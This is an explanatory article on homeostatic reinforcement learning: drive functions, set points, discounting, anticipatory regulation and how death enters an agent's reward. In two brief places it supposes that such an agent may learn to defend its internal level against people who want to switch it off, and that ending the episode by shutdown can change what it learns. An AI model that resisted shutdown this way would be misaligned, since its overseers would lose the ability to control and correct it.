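# Homeostatic reinforcement learning and artificial agents that regulate internal variables

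## Homeostasis, set points and learning from reward

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is a method of training artificial agents in which reward depends on the agent's internal condition. The designer gives the agent one or more internal variables, such as a store of energy or a body temperature, and sets a target level for each. The agent gains reward when its actions bring the variables closer to those levels and loses reward when they push the variables away. The method combines physiology, which studies how living things keep their internal conditions steady, with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Researchers have used it to model eating, drinking and addiction in animals, and to train simulated agents that regulate their own internal variables.

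### Keeping the inside steady

Homeostasis means keeping a system's internal conditions within the range it needs to keep working. The idea goes back to the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who observed that the body holds its temperature and blood sugar roughly constant while its surroundings change. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, stresses that Bernard saw a stable interior as a precondition for a free and independent life, not a by-product of it. In 1878 Bernard went further and wrote that every vital mechanism has only one purpose, to keep the internal environment constant (quoted in *Modelling the behaviour of physiological processes*).

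According to *Background compensation revisited*, the American physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word "homeostasis" in 1929 and formed it from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" to allow for variation. In 1932 he described homeostasis as a condition "which may vary, but is relatively constant".

Most accounts of how bodies manage this begin with negative feedback, usually explained with a thermostat. A thermometer measures room temperature, the regulated variable, and the thermostat compares the reading with a set point, say 20 °C. A heater or cooler then acts to reduce any difference. If the room cools to 18 °C, the heater turns on. As the room warms, the difference shrinks and the heater turns off. The feedback is called "negative" because the response opposes the change that triggered it.

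The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, described the same loop for blood sugar. When blood glucose falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and the liver turns its stored glycogen into glucose. Appetite also rises, and the animal eats. When blood glucose climbs, the pancreas releases more insulin, and above 0.18 per cent the kidneys start passing glucose into the urine. Ashby deliberately treated eating as part of this regulation, just like a gland's secretion. He noted that a thirsty fish only has to swallow, while an antelope must search, travel and find a way down to the river, yet both are regulating the water in their blood. If he is right, behaviour is another way to keep an internal variable in range, and learning to behave well is partly learning to regulate such variables.

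The body may not contain set points in the way a thermostat does. Some biologists hold that a steady level is a "settling point", where opposing processes happen to balance, and *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* disputes that blood glucose and calcium have set points. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) answer that one can always redescribe such a balance as a system with a set point, using an energy function that is lowest where the processes settle. This defends the mathematical description but doesn't settle whether the body actually contains set points. There is less room for dispute in an artificial agent, because a programmer writes the set point in.

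A thermostat also has to wait for the room to get cold. Billman describes the alternative, feedforward control, using a furnace that starts as soon as somebody opens a window in winter, before the temperature drops. The furnace needs extra information from a sensor on the window, while animals get such information from learning and experience. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer named regulation ahead of need allostasis. *Stratodynamics* lists standard examples: cortisol rises before waking, blood pressure rises before exertion, and the pancreas can begin releasing insulin at the sight or smell of food. Physiologists still argue over whether allostasis is an alternative to homeostasis or a part of it, and Billman counts feedforward control as one way bodies achieve homeostasis. Under either view, acting ahead of need requires a prediction, which a thermostat does not make.

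### Ashby's homeostat

Feedback works only if it is connected the right way round. A thermostat with one component reversed will heat a room that is already too hot. Ashby asked how a nervous system gets the right connections when nobody has put them there, and his recurring example was a kitten encountering a fire. At first the kitten may sniff at the fire, stalk it or walk into it. An experienced cat sits at a distance where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire grows or dies down.

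Ashby defined an animal's essential variables as those that must stay within certain limits for the animal to survive. Systolic blood pressure is an essential variable because a man will soon die if his drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one does him no harm. Ashby considered behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. The values beyond which a system stops functioning are its viability limits, and most of the artificial agents in this field have them in some form.

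He then built a machine to fit the definition. The homeostat, finished in 1948, had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The angles of the magnets were the variables to be held near the centre. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to its own magnet's deviation, and this current moved their magnets. Some settings of strength and polarity returned every magnet to the centre after a nudge, while others made the magnets move away from it faster and faster.

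The machine was unusual because each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, whose electrical values Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. Four such switches allow 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. As long as a magnet stayed within about 45° of centre, its switch did not move. When the magnet swung further, a relay closed and the switch moved to its next position, which changed the unit's wiring. The switch kept stepping until it reached a setting that brought the magnet back. The homeostat therefore had an ordinary feedback loop, which moved the magnets, and a slower one, which changed the first loop whenever it failed. Ashby called this ultrastability. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2006) describes it in his lectures as a secondary feedback that acts on the system's parameters.

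The homeostat worked on a small scale. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the magnet swung away from its centre, the switch stepped once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed it again, three settings failed before a fourth held. He then tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he designed the machine, and it reached a stable setting again. It became unstable when he removed the fibre, so the new setting depended on the fibre. Ashby observed that an automatic pilot with its connections to the ailerons reversed would roll the aircraft further and further over. A homeostat in the same position would do so only until its switches began to move.

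Ashby could also train the homeostat. He wanted magnet 2 to move the opposite way when he pushed magnet 1, and whenever it did not, he forced magnet 3 past its limit. After two such punishments, the machine gave the response he wanted and kept giving it. Punishment here only means forcing a variable out of range, which is close to what the word means in a homeostatic agent today. It is debatable whether this should be called punishment, because Ashby had set the limit himself and a magnet at 60° did the homeostat no injury. Philosophers have since criticized this weakness.

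A plainer defect of the scheme as a theory of learning is that its search is blind. By Ashby's own account, each new trial is different from the last but no better. The machine keeps no record of which settings nearly worked, and it changes them only after something has gone wrong. The switching therefore has to start well inside the fatal limits, because an animal that changed its behavior only at the point of death would have time for just one trial.

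### Hull's drives and their difficulties

In 1943, the American psychologist Clark Hull published his drive-reduction theory, in which the state of the body guides learning instead of only setting off a random change. In this theory, a need is a departure from the body's best internal state, and it produces a drive that motivates the animal to act. An animal repeats whatever has reduced its drive. Food rewards a hungry rat because it makes the rat less hungry. Modern versions use a formula to express the drive as a number that measures how far the internal state is from its set points. The theory dominated the psychology of motivation through the 1940s and 1950s, then lost support because it could not explain some findings.

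Animals eat and drink before they have a deficit to reduce, and they shiver at a signal that cold is coming. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Animals received a distinctive cue before each daily injection. Their temperature fell markedly on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves at the cue, even though their temperature was normal at that moment and warming moved it away from the set point. A theory in which present deficits drive behaviour cannot explain this response.

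Money is also hard to explain with Hull's theory. People work for it, and rats work for a light that comes on before a meal, but neither reward reduces a drive when it arrives.

Perhaps the most damaging evidence came from experiments that bypassed the mouth. Food injected into a vein corrects the deficit as surely as food eaten, but animals do not find it rewarding. Food delivered to the stomach by tube rewarded them in some experiments but not in others. One study tested the effect with water. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for a drink. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and added a yellow one, which gave water by mouth to one group and sent the same amount into the stomachs of the other. The first group switched to the yellow key, pecked it frequently, and slowed down as their thirst eased. The second group never adopted it, although it would have relieved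 their thirst just as well.

It is less clear what makes an animal stop drinking. In the same line of experiments, the animals stopped after a certain total of water, whichever route it took. But Ashby mentions dogs with an opening in the gullet that kept anything they swallowed from reaching the stomach. These dogs drank roughly the amount they lacked and then stopped. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but neither fits an animal driven only by its present deficit, because the first animals ignored a key that would have reduced their deficit and the dogs stopped drinking while theirs was unchanged.

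### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning supplies much of what Hull lacked, and a simple example can introduce its vocabulary. A simulated animal lives on a row of five squares, with food on the rightmost. It has an energy store that holds from 0 to 100 units. The store loses one unit at every time step and gains ten from each mouthful of food. The simulation ends if the store reaches zero. The designer has chosen 70 as the best level, called the set point.

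The steady loss matters because without it an agent could reach its set point once and never act again. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that in the earlier theory the internal state stayed the same if the agent did nothing.

The animal's *state* is everything its choice may depend on: which square it stands on and how much energy it has, for example square 2 with 41 units. Its *actions* are to step left, step right, eat or wait. After each action it receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and learning means improving the policy. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less:

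r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts as 7.29 now. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward the animal can expect from that state if it follows its policy.

The animal has to learn these values by estimating them. A common method is to compare what it expected with what it got, and to move the estimate part of the way towards what it got. In a simple example that ignores the energy level, a meal gives a reward of 10 and ends the trial, and all estimates start at zero. If the animal corrects each estimate by half the error, its first meal raises the value of the food square from 0 to 5. On the next trial, it steps from the neighbouring square on to the food square. The step earns no reward, but it leads to a square now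 worth 5, or 4.5 after discounting, so the neighbouring square's value rises from 0 to 2.25. After many trials, the food square settles at 10, the one beside it at 9, and the one before that at 8.1. The animal now values squares where it has never eaten. Money and lights that signal dinner can gain value in the same way.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning also explains why an animal might eat before it has a deficit. Suppose a bell signals that food will be unavailable for forty steps. An animal that starts at its set point of 70 and does nothing will drift down to 30, averaging 20 units from the set point. If it first eats its way up to 90, it will end at 50 and average only 10 units from the set point. With a discount factor close to 1, this benefit outweighs the initial move away from the set point. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) make this point more generally in *Linking Homeostasis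 to Reinforcement Learning*. Because reinforcement learning controls a sequence of future states, an agent with a fixed set point can behave as if it were practising allostasis.

Learning alone does not explain why food injected into a vein is not rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin therefore also assume that the brain judges a meal by its taste and smell and computes the reward from that estimate before digestion begins. This would also explain why saccharin is rewarding even though it has no calories.

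This leaves open where the reward comes from. Yoshida and colleagues write that, in standard practice, the designer of the model decides that beforehand. If the designer of the toy animal awarded one point per mouthful, a mouthful would be worth as much at 95 units as at 5, and the best policy would be to sit on the food square and eat for ever. Keramati and Gutkin criticise a similar gap in psychology, which held that animals seek reward but defined reward as whatever animals seek. They derive reward from the state of the body instead. A mouthful that takes the store from 41 to 51 brings it nearer to 70 and earns a positive reward, while the same mouthful at 70 overshoots and earns a negative one.

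A designer still decided that energy should count and that 70 was the right amount. Natural selection settled such things for cats by eliminating those whose regulation failed, whereas a programmer chose the simulation's values and could change them at any time. Some researchers nevertheless expect a great deal from agents of this kind. Laurencon and colleagues cite a proposal by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio for robots whose feelings would arise directly from their internal states. A simulated animal that feeds itself on time is evidence that the training worked, but not necessarily of much more. It is unclear whether the animal itself stands to lose anything when its store runs down, or whether the loss is only its designer's. Agents built this way might be safer than agents that chase an unlimited score, since more food adds nothing once the store is full, but they might also be more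 dangerous, since an agent with a level to defend may learn to defend it against people who want to switch it off.

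## How keeping a variable near its set point becomes a reward

To reward an agent for the state of its body, a designer has to decide how large each reward is and how a shortage of food compares with a shortage of water. In 1994, Hugues Bersini punished a simulated agent whenever an internal variable left a permitted zone, and in 2006, George Konidaris and Andrew Barto generated reward from differences in drive. In *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), Keramati and Gutkin explicitly defined drive as a distance from the set points, which let them prove what an agent trained on it would do. They added most of the simulations in 2014.

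### The drive function

Let hᵢ be the current level of one regulated variable, h*ᵢ its set point, and H the full list of current levels. The drive is

D(H) = (Σᵢ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The drive is calculated by raising the absolute difference between each variable and its set point to the power n, adding up the results and taking the m-th root. It is zero when every variable is at its set point, and it grows as the variables move away from there in any direction.

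An action has an outcome K, which lists how much it changes each variable. It moves the internal state from Hₜ to Hₜ + Kₜ, and the homeostatic reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ + Kₜ)

The original papers assign the letters differently. Yoshida and colleagues use m for the power and r for the root. In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin wrote that m = n = 1 gives Euclidean (straight-line) distance, but this requires m = n = 2. The behaviour they wanted from the model requires n > m > 1.

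With n = 4, m = 2 and a single variable, the drive is the square of the variable's distance from its set point. An animal that is four units short of energy has a drive of 16. One unit of food lowers the drive to 9, which gives a reward of 7. For an animal that is two units short, the same food lowers the drive from 4 to 1 and gives a reward of 3, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If an animal that is one unit short eats three units, it ends up two units over. Its drive rises from 1 to 4, and its reward is −3.

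Reward increases with meal size only until the meal fills the deficit. At a deficit of 4, meals of one, two, three and four units give rewards of 7, 12, 15 and 16, but a meal of five units gives 15 and a meal of six gives 12. Earlier models multiplied meal size by the animal's level of need, so reward kept rising in proportion to the size of the meal. Keramati and Gutkin show that their formula reduces to this one for small meals. At a deficit of 4, the earlier formula gives 8 for one unit, close to their formula's 7, but 32 for four units, double their formula's 16. Experimenters could distinguish between the two accounts by offering an animal more than it needs.

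Existing data agree with the formula, but they are a weak test of it. In a progressive-ratio experiment, a rat must press a lever more times for each successive reward until it gives up. Rats keep pressing longer when the reward is bigger and when they are hungrier, as almost any sensible theory of hunger would predict.

### Competing needs and risk

When an animal has two needs at once, the reward for meeting one depends on the other. Suppose an animal is two units short of energy and four units short of water. Its drive is √(2⁴ + 4⁴), or about 16.49. One unit of food lowers the drive to √(1⁴ + 4⁴), or about 16.03, for a reward of about 0.46. The same food gave a reward of 3 when the animal had all the water it needed. One unit of water would give a reward of about 6.64, so the animal should drink first.

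When the root m is above 1, a large deficit in one variable shrinks the reward for correcting another. If m were 1, the drive would be a sum with one term for each variable, and food would be equally rewarding however thirsty the animal was. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which thirst weakened animals' learned responses for food and a calcium shortage reduced their appetite for phosphorus. Hunger also inhibits sexual behaviour.

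Risk aversion arises because drive rises more steeply as the deficit grows. An animal with a deficit of 4 that is certain to get two units of food earns a reward of 12. With an even chance of four units or nothing, it earns 16 or 0, an average of 8. Both options provide two units of food on average, but the first two units reduce drive by 12 and the next two by only 4. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could move between two compartments with equal average payoffs, one steadier than the other. They matched the average food to the energy the agent used, so it stayed near its set point on average. The agent learned to prefer the steadier compartment.

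Yoshida and colleagues also describe such agents as loss-averse. This is true of single steps, since at a deficit of 4, gaining a unit gives a reward of 7 and losing one gives a reward of −9. But people often gamble to avoid a certain loss, and these agents won't. A certain loss of one unit gives a reward of −9, while an even chance of losing two units or none gives −10 on average. Keramati and Gutkin note that their drive function doesn't yet explain the difference between people's attitudes to risky gains and to risky losses.

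Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of exponents that would reproduce the behaviour, so these matches don't independently confirm the curve. But one formula with two exponents covers several patterns that other models treat separately or miss.

Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on sodium appetite in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. Rats that are short of sodium eagerly drink strong salt solutions that they normally avoid. They like lithium salt just as much, apparently because it tastes similar, but not potassium salt. The team tuned simulated rats until potassium made up about a tenth of what they drank when sodium was also available, as it did for real rats. They then compared the simulated rats' reward prediction errors, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected,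 with dopamine signals recorded from real rats. Both grew with sodium deprivation and shrank as sodium levels recovered.

Unlike the lever-pressing results, this connects the theory to a measurement inside the brain. But the team tuned the set point, among other quantities, and sodium was the only regulated variable. With one variable, the drive depends only on the ratio n/m, so the experiment doesn't show how needs compete.

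### Why the most reward means the least deviation

The main mathematical result is that an agent that collects as much discounted reward as possible also keeps its discounted drive as low as possible. Call the drives along a path D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on. Each reward is the difference between two neighbouring drives, so the total is

discounted reward = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

D₁ appears twice, once as −D₁ at the end of the first step and once as +γD₁ at the start of the second. Together these make −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way, the two appearances of D₂ make −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting all the terms gives

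discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the discounted drive. The agent can't change its starting drive, D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1, so the path with the most reward must be the path with the least discounted drive.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the drive falls from 4 to 2 to 0. The rewards are 2 and 2, and their discounted total is 2 + 1.8 = 3.8. The discounted sum of the drives after the start is 2, and subtracting 1 − γ times this sum from the starting drive gives the same total, 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.8. On a second path, the drive rises from 4 to 6 before falling to 2 and then 0. The rewards are −2, 4 and 2, and their discounted total is −2 + 3.6 + 1.62 = 3.22. The discounted sum of the drives is now 6 + 1.8 = 7.8, and 4 − 0.1 × 7.8 is also 3.22.

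The proof assumes that every path ends at the set point. The final drive appears only once in the sum, because no further step begins from it, and it drops out only if it is zero. If a path of w steps ends anywhere else, one has to subtract a further γʷ times the final drive. This term is negligible in a long run if the drive stays bounded, but it can be large if the run ends early, for instance because the agent dies.

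The algebra does not depend on n or m. The theorem holds for any drive function that is zero at the set point, even if Keramati and Gutkin are wrong about the drive's shape. The theorem is therefore not evidence that animals have a drive of this shape, or any drive at all.

Yoshida and colleagues also mention a link with reward shaping, a technique in which a programmer gives an agent extra reward for making progress so that it learns faster. Some forms of this extra reward provably leave the best policy unchanged. The homeostatic reward equals a shaping term of that form, Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁, minus a penalty of (1 − γ)Dₜ₊₁ for the drive that remains after the step. The penalty determines which policy is best, while the shaping term gives the agent immediate feedback on whether a step helped.

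A theorem about the best policy doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it. The agent has to learn what to do in each combination of internal and external conditions. The toy animal has five squares and 101 energy levels, which makes 505 states. Adding a water store with 101 levels would raise that to 51,005. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that this growth in the number of states makes learning practically impossible with many variables, unless the learning method exploits the structure of the problem.

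Keramati and Gutkin also suggest a shortcut that animals may use. If a rat learned a habit when mildly hungry and its total drive later doubles, it could double the value it gives to every habitual action. This would make a hungry rat work harder for water as well as food, and some researchers have argued that such general energizing does occur. Keramati and Gutkin show that the shortcut is exact only if all the deficits have grown in the same proportion.

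### Why the agent has to discount

With γ equal to 1, the two example paths give the same total reward. The direct path gives 2 + 2 = 4, and the detour gives −2 + 4 + 2 = 4. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel out, so the total depends only on the drives at the start and end of the path. An agent could let itself nearly starve without losing any total reward, provided it recovered later.

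Keramati and Gutkin compare regulating an internal variable to an hour's walk over hills between a fixed drop-off point and a fixed pick-up point. Height stands for drive, so walking downhill brings reward and walking uphill takes it away. If early and late steps count equally, every route gives the same total reward, because the climbs and descents must add up to the difference in height between the two points. If early steps count for more, the best route goes straight down and stays at the bottom as long as possible before climbing to the pick-up point.

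They take this as a reason why animals discount future rewards, because an animal that didn't would have no motive to keep its body stable. The argument works only if reward is a *change* in drive. If a designer instead penalized the agent by its full drive at every step, the total penalty without discounting would be 2 for the direct path and 8 for the detour, and the agent would take the direct path. So the result shows that discounting is necessary for homeostatic reward as they define it, not for regulation in general.

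The direct path's advantage over the detour also depends on the discount factor γ. It is 0.58 at γ = 0.9 but only about 0.06 at γ = 0.99, which a noisy learner may struggle to detect. A lower γ, however, makes the agent neglect distant deviations from the set point. At γ = 0.9, a drive of 10 fifty steps ahead counts for about 0.05 now.

Discounting also affects the order in which an agent does things. At γ = 0.9, going from a drive of 4 down to 2 and back gives a total discounted reward of 0.2, while going from 4 up to 6 and back gives −0.2. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that an animal offered a helpful outcome and a harmful one will take the helpful one first.

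### Acting before the need

Hull's theory could not explain why animals warm themselves before they are cold. Keramati and Gutkin worked through a simple case in which an animal at its normal temperature receives a signal that cold is coming. The cold will lower its temperature by two degrees. If the animal shivers in advance, its temperature returns to normal one step after the cold arrives.

If the animal does nothing, its temperature falls two degrees below normal and then recovers. With drive equal to the squared deviation, the drives are 0, 0, 4 and 0, and at γ = 0.9 the discounted reward is −0.36. If the animal first warms itself by one degree, it is one degree too hot and then one degree too cold. The drives are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the discounted reward is −0.19. Shivering early is the better choice even though it first moves the animal away from its set point. Keramati and Gutkin prove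 that, for a discount factor close to 1, the best response is to offset about half the coming drop in advance. At exactly 1, every response gives a total reward of zero, so the animal has no reason to prepare.

The animal shivers before the cold arrives because drive is the square of the deviation, which makes two small deviations less bad than one large one. If drive were the plain deviation, doing nothing would earn −0.18 and shivering would still earn −0.19, so the animal would wait for the cold. Squaring the deviation also makes the animal avoid risk.

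Keramati and Gutkin then simulated the ethanol experiment, in which rats learned to warm themselves at a cue that came before a cooling injection. On each trial, the simulated agent saw the cue and either started a warming response or did nothing. One hour later it received the ethanol regardless of its choice, and the researchers recorded its temperature four times, at half-hour intervals. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of the changes in drive over the following 24 hours.

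Doing nothing led to a larger deviation than the warming response did, so it was punished more. On average across 500 simulated agents, the warming response became steadily more common and the drop in temperature faded. When the researchers then gave the cue without the ethanol, the response pushed the agent's temperature above the set point. Both results match those from the rats.

The simulation shows that a reward based on deviations from the set point can teach an agent to cause a deviation, which critics of drive reduction thought impossible. It doesn't show how an animal discovers the warming response, because the agent had only two options, one of them correct. The 24-hour reward also meant that the agent didn't have to connect a choice with its effects hours later.

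In models of allostasis, the prediction of cold shifts the set point, and the body corrects towards the new target. Keramati and Gutkin leave the set point unchanged and explain the rat's response to the cue by the learned value of the action. Incentive salience theory, associated with the psychologist Kent Berridge, holds that an animal multiplies a stored value by its present level of need. On Keramati and Gutkin's reading, this theory, like Hull's, cannot explain the response because the rat has no present need when the cue appears.

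Regulated variables can also affect one another, so an agent may have to move one away from its set point to bring another back. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever. An infection disturbs the immune system, and the body responds by raising its temperature, which helps bring the immune signals back to normal. The fever increases the error for a while but reduces the total error over the whole illness.

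An agent can't learn that a state is fatal by dying in it, so it has to learn to avoid extreme states before reaching them. Keramati and Gutkin tested whether trial and error makes this possible, using an agent that knew nothing at first, started 30 units from its set point and moved its internal state one unit at a time. Over a million trials it never went more than 40 units away. Each step outward brought an immediate punishment, so the agent learned to turn back long before it reached any extreme. Among 100,000 agents run for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. This is reassuring for a body that changes gradually and under the agent's own control, but an agent that could fall off a cliff in one step would get no earlier punishment to learn from.

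### Drive as surprise

Keramati and Gutkin give the drive a second interpretation, in terms of probability. Evolution has left each species with a narrow range of internal states in which one normally finds its members. Let p(H) be the probability of finding an organism in state H. Its surprise is −ln p(H), which is small for common states and large for rare ones. In this technical sense surprise is a property of the state, and the organism need not feel surprised. Keramati and Gutkin propose that

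p(H) ∝ e^(−D(H))

Surprise, the negative logarithm of p(H), equals the drive plus a constant that cancels when two states are compared. With n = 4, m = 2 and one variable, p(H) is a bell curve centred on the set point. The set point is about 55 times as probable as a deficit of 2 and nearly nine million times as probable as a deficit of 4. A meal that reduces the drive by 3 also reduces surprise by 3, so the homeostatic reward equals the fall in surprise.

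This link is a proposal about the form of p(H), and the theorem does not depend on it. Nearly any drive function that rises steeply enough can be turned into a probability distribution in the same way. The proposal would have real content if the drive inferred from animals' choices matched a separate measurement of how often members of their species occupy each internal state. An individual's history wouldn't work for this test, because a starving animal spends most of its time in a state that it still works to leave.

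The reason for the link is that surprise is the central quantity in neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy theory, which holds that organisms act to keep their surprise low. The two theories largely agree about what an organism achieves but disagree about how. In free-energy models, the organism makes approximate inferences about the causes of its sensations and acts to lower a quantity that stands in for surprise. It needs no separate reward signal. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the brain has to compute a reward from the internal state and pass it to a learning system, and the organism becomes stable only through what that system learns.

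Keramati and Gutkin regard free energy as a theory of what problem the organism solves, and their own as a theory of the procedure it uses. A free-energy model can fail when the simplifying assumptions behind its inferences are poor, while a homeostatic agent has the weaknesses of whatever reinforcement learning algorithm it runs. Keramati and Gutkin see an advantage in keeping reward, because psychologists have a century of results about how animals learn from it.

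### Open tests and known gaps

Experiments could contradict some of the theory's predictions. Keramati and Gutkin expect that an animal can learn to press a lever for warmth when it sees a signal for cold, whereas allostasis, as they describe it, allows only reflexive anticipatory responses. They also simulated an agent that received one gram of food per lever press for an hour and an eighth of a gram afterwards. After such a change, an ordinary feedback controller switches directly from a slow, steady rate of pressing to a faster one. The homeostatic agent first waits for its usual interval because it still expects a full gram. When it gets an eighth, it presses in a burst to make up the shortfall, then settles at a rate between the old one and the burst.

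Keramati and Gutkin's published theory also has gaps, which they acknowledge. Its set points are fixed, although a shifting set point might explain why drug users come to need larger doses. Later models of cocaine addiction extended the theory in that direction. The agent knows its internal state exactly, whereas real interoception, the sensing of one's own internal state, is noisy. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that errors in interoception may play a part in disorders such as anorexia nervosa. The drive is also symmetrical, so a shortage raises it as much as an equal excess.

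Some rewards have no obvious connection to a regulated variable. For example, animals seek company and explore new places, and the 2014 theory explained neither. Yoshida and colleagues cite more recent evidence that the brain regulates social contact much as it regulates food and water, and a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points. These extensions broaden the theory but make it harder to refute, because researchers can propose a new variable for any behaviour that doesn't fit. They can at least measure body temperature independently.

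Other behaviour works against bodily stability. Parents sacrifice themselves for their young, and Keramati and Gutkin accept that survival is only a means to reproduction and may be sacrificed for it. People also eat much more than they need, which Keramati and Gutkin can reproduce only by adding a term for tasty food to drive reduction.

In *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*, Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019) credit homeostatic reinforcement learning with explaining satiety, risk aversion and competition between needs, but set out several challenges to it. They argue that either survival constraints or active inference could overcome these problems. A survival constraint would rule out some internal states, whereas the drive function only penalizes them. Active inference is a family of models, based on the free-energy theory, in which an agent acts to bring about the sensations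 it expects.

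## What death and damage count for in the agent's objective

The drive function assigns a number to every internal state, but not to death. In most simulations, the agent dies when a regulated variable crosses a viability limit. The program then ends the run, known as an episode, and the agent collects no further reward. Death therefore lowers the agent's total reward if the rewards it would have collected by staying alive add up to a positive number, and raises it if they add up to a negative one.

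### What an early end costs

Keramati and Gutkin's equivalence proof covers only paths that end at the set point, so it excludes an agent that starves. The calculation below extends their algebra to that case, but the result is not theirs.

Suppose life ends at step T with the drive at D_T, and every later reward is zero. Collecting the terms as before gives

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … up to step T − 1) − γ^(T−1) × D_T

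The last term is the price of death. Now take an agent that reaches the same drive at step T but lives on at that drive for ever. From step T onwards, its drives cost

(1 − γ)(γ^(T−1) + γ^T + γ^(T+1) + …) × D_T

The series in the second bracket adds up to γ^(T−1)/(1 − γ), so the penalty is again γ^(T−1) × D_T. Under drive-reduction reward, dying at a given drive yields the same return as living at that drive for ever. The reward is the change in drive, so an agent whose drive stays constant receives zero reward, as a dead agent does.

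If the reward is instead −D, a penalty equal to the full drive, the agent receives a penalty at every step it stays alive unless its drive is zero, and dying ends the penalties.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can either hold its drive at 2 forever or die on the next step at a drive of 10. If the reward is −D, living scores −(2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + …) = −20 and dying scores −10, so the agent does better by dying. If the reward is drive reduction, living scores 0 because the drive never changes, and dying scores 2 − 10 = −8, so the agent does better by living.

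A more far-sighted agent has even more reason to die when the reward is −D. At γ = 0.99, the return is −200 for living and still −10 for dying. In general, dying at a drive of 10 gives the higher return whenever the steady drive is above 10 × (1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.1 at γ = 0.99.

Drive reduction gives the right answer in this example only because starvation is the only way the agent can die. Suppose instead that the agent is at its set point and can step off a cliff, which ends the episode before its energy changes. Stepping off scores 0. Surviving scores −1 if the agent has to forage and its drive rises to 1 and stays there. The agent therefore scores higher by stepping off the cliff, because dying there scores the same as keeping its drive at zero forever.

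In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents, the first of which could reach food and either eat it or pass it to the second. The episode ended for both if either spent ten steps in a row at low energy. When the reward depended only on the first agent's own drive, it rarely passed any food, and training didn't make the episodes longer. If the second agent starved while the first was well fed, the first received no penalty for the early end, whereas passing food put its own energy at risk.

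What the agent learns about death also depends on how the algorithm treats what follows it. Simulations usually restart a dead agent with a fresh body. If the learning algorithm treated the restart as the next step of the same life, the drop in drive from 10 to 0 would earn a reward of 10. Discounted to 9, that reward would exceed the 8 the agent lost by dying, leaving a net gain at least until the fresh body began to run down. The same arithmetic applies to switching an agent off, if that also ends the episode.

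*Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several homeostatic rewards in agents with continuous motor control and found that the difference in drive worked best. That fits the first example, but the difference in drive also gives the agent immediate feedback on whether a step helped, which could also explain the result.

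### Building survival into the reward

The simplest remedy is to reward the agent for staying alive. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on robot locomotion, gives the agent a constant positive reward at every step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. In the first example above, a bonus of 3 for each step survived would raise the total reward for living under −D from −20 to 10, while the total for dying would stay at −10.

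A bonus of 0.5 would only reduce the penalty for staying alive to 15, and the agent would still do better to die. The bonus has to exceed 1 in this example, and the designer can't work out this threshold without knowing roughly how high the drive will be. If the bonus were very large, the agent would do best to prolong the episode at almost any level of deprivation.

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, objected that hand-made rewards don't guarantee survival, and derived one from the probability of staying alive. In his formulation, each state s carries a probability p(s) that the agent survives the next step. The viability limit becomes a gradual rise in danger, with p always above zero. The chance of surviving a given sequence of steps is the product of these probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent adds rewards up, so Yoshida took logarithms, which turn the product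 into a sum:

r = log p(s)

This reward is zero when survival is certain and negative otherwise, so the agent is never paid for finding food. It only loses less.

Maximizing the average of these sums can differ from maximizing the chance of survival, because luck affects which states the agent visits. Suppose one policy always gives a 50 per cent chance of surviving the whole episode. Another leads with equal probability to a place where the chance is 90 per cent or to one where it is 20 per cent. The second policy gives a better overall chance of survival, 55 per cent, but its average logarithm is −0.86 against −0.69 for the first, so the first earns more reward on average. Yoshida's proof shows that an agent maximizing this reward maximizes a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, which can be below the true value.

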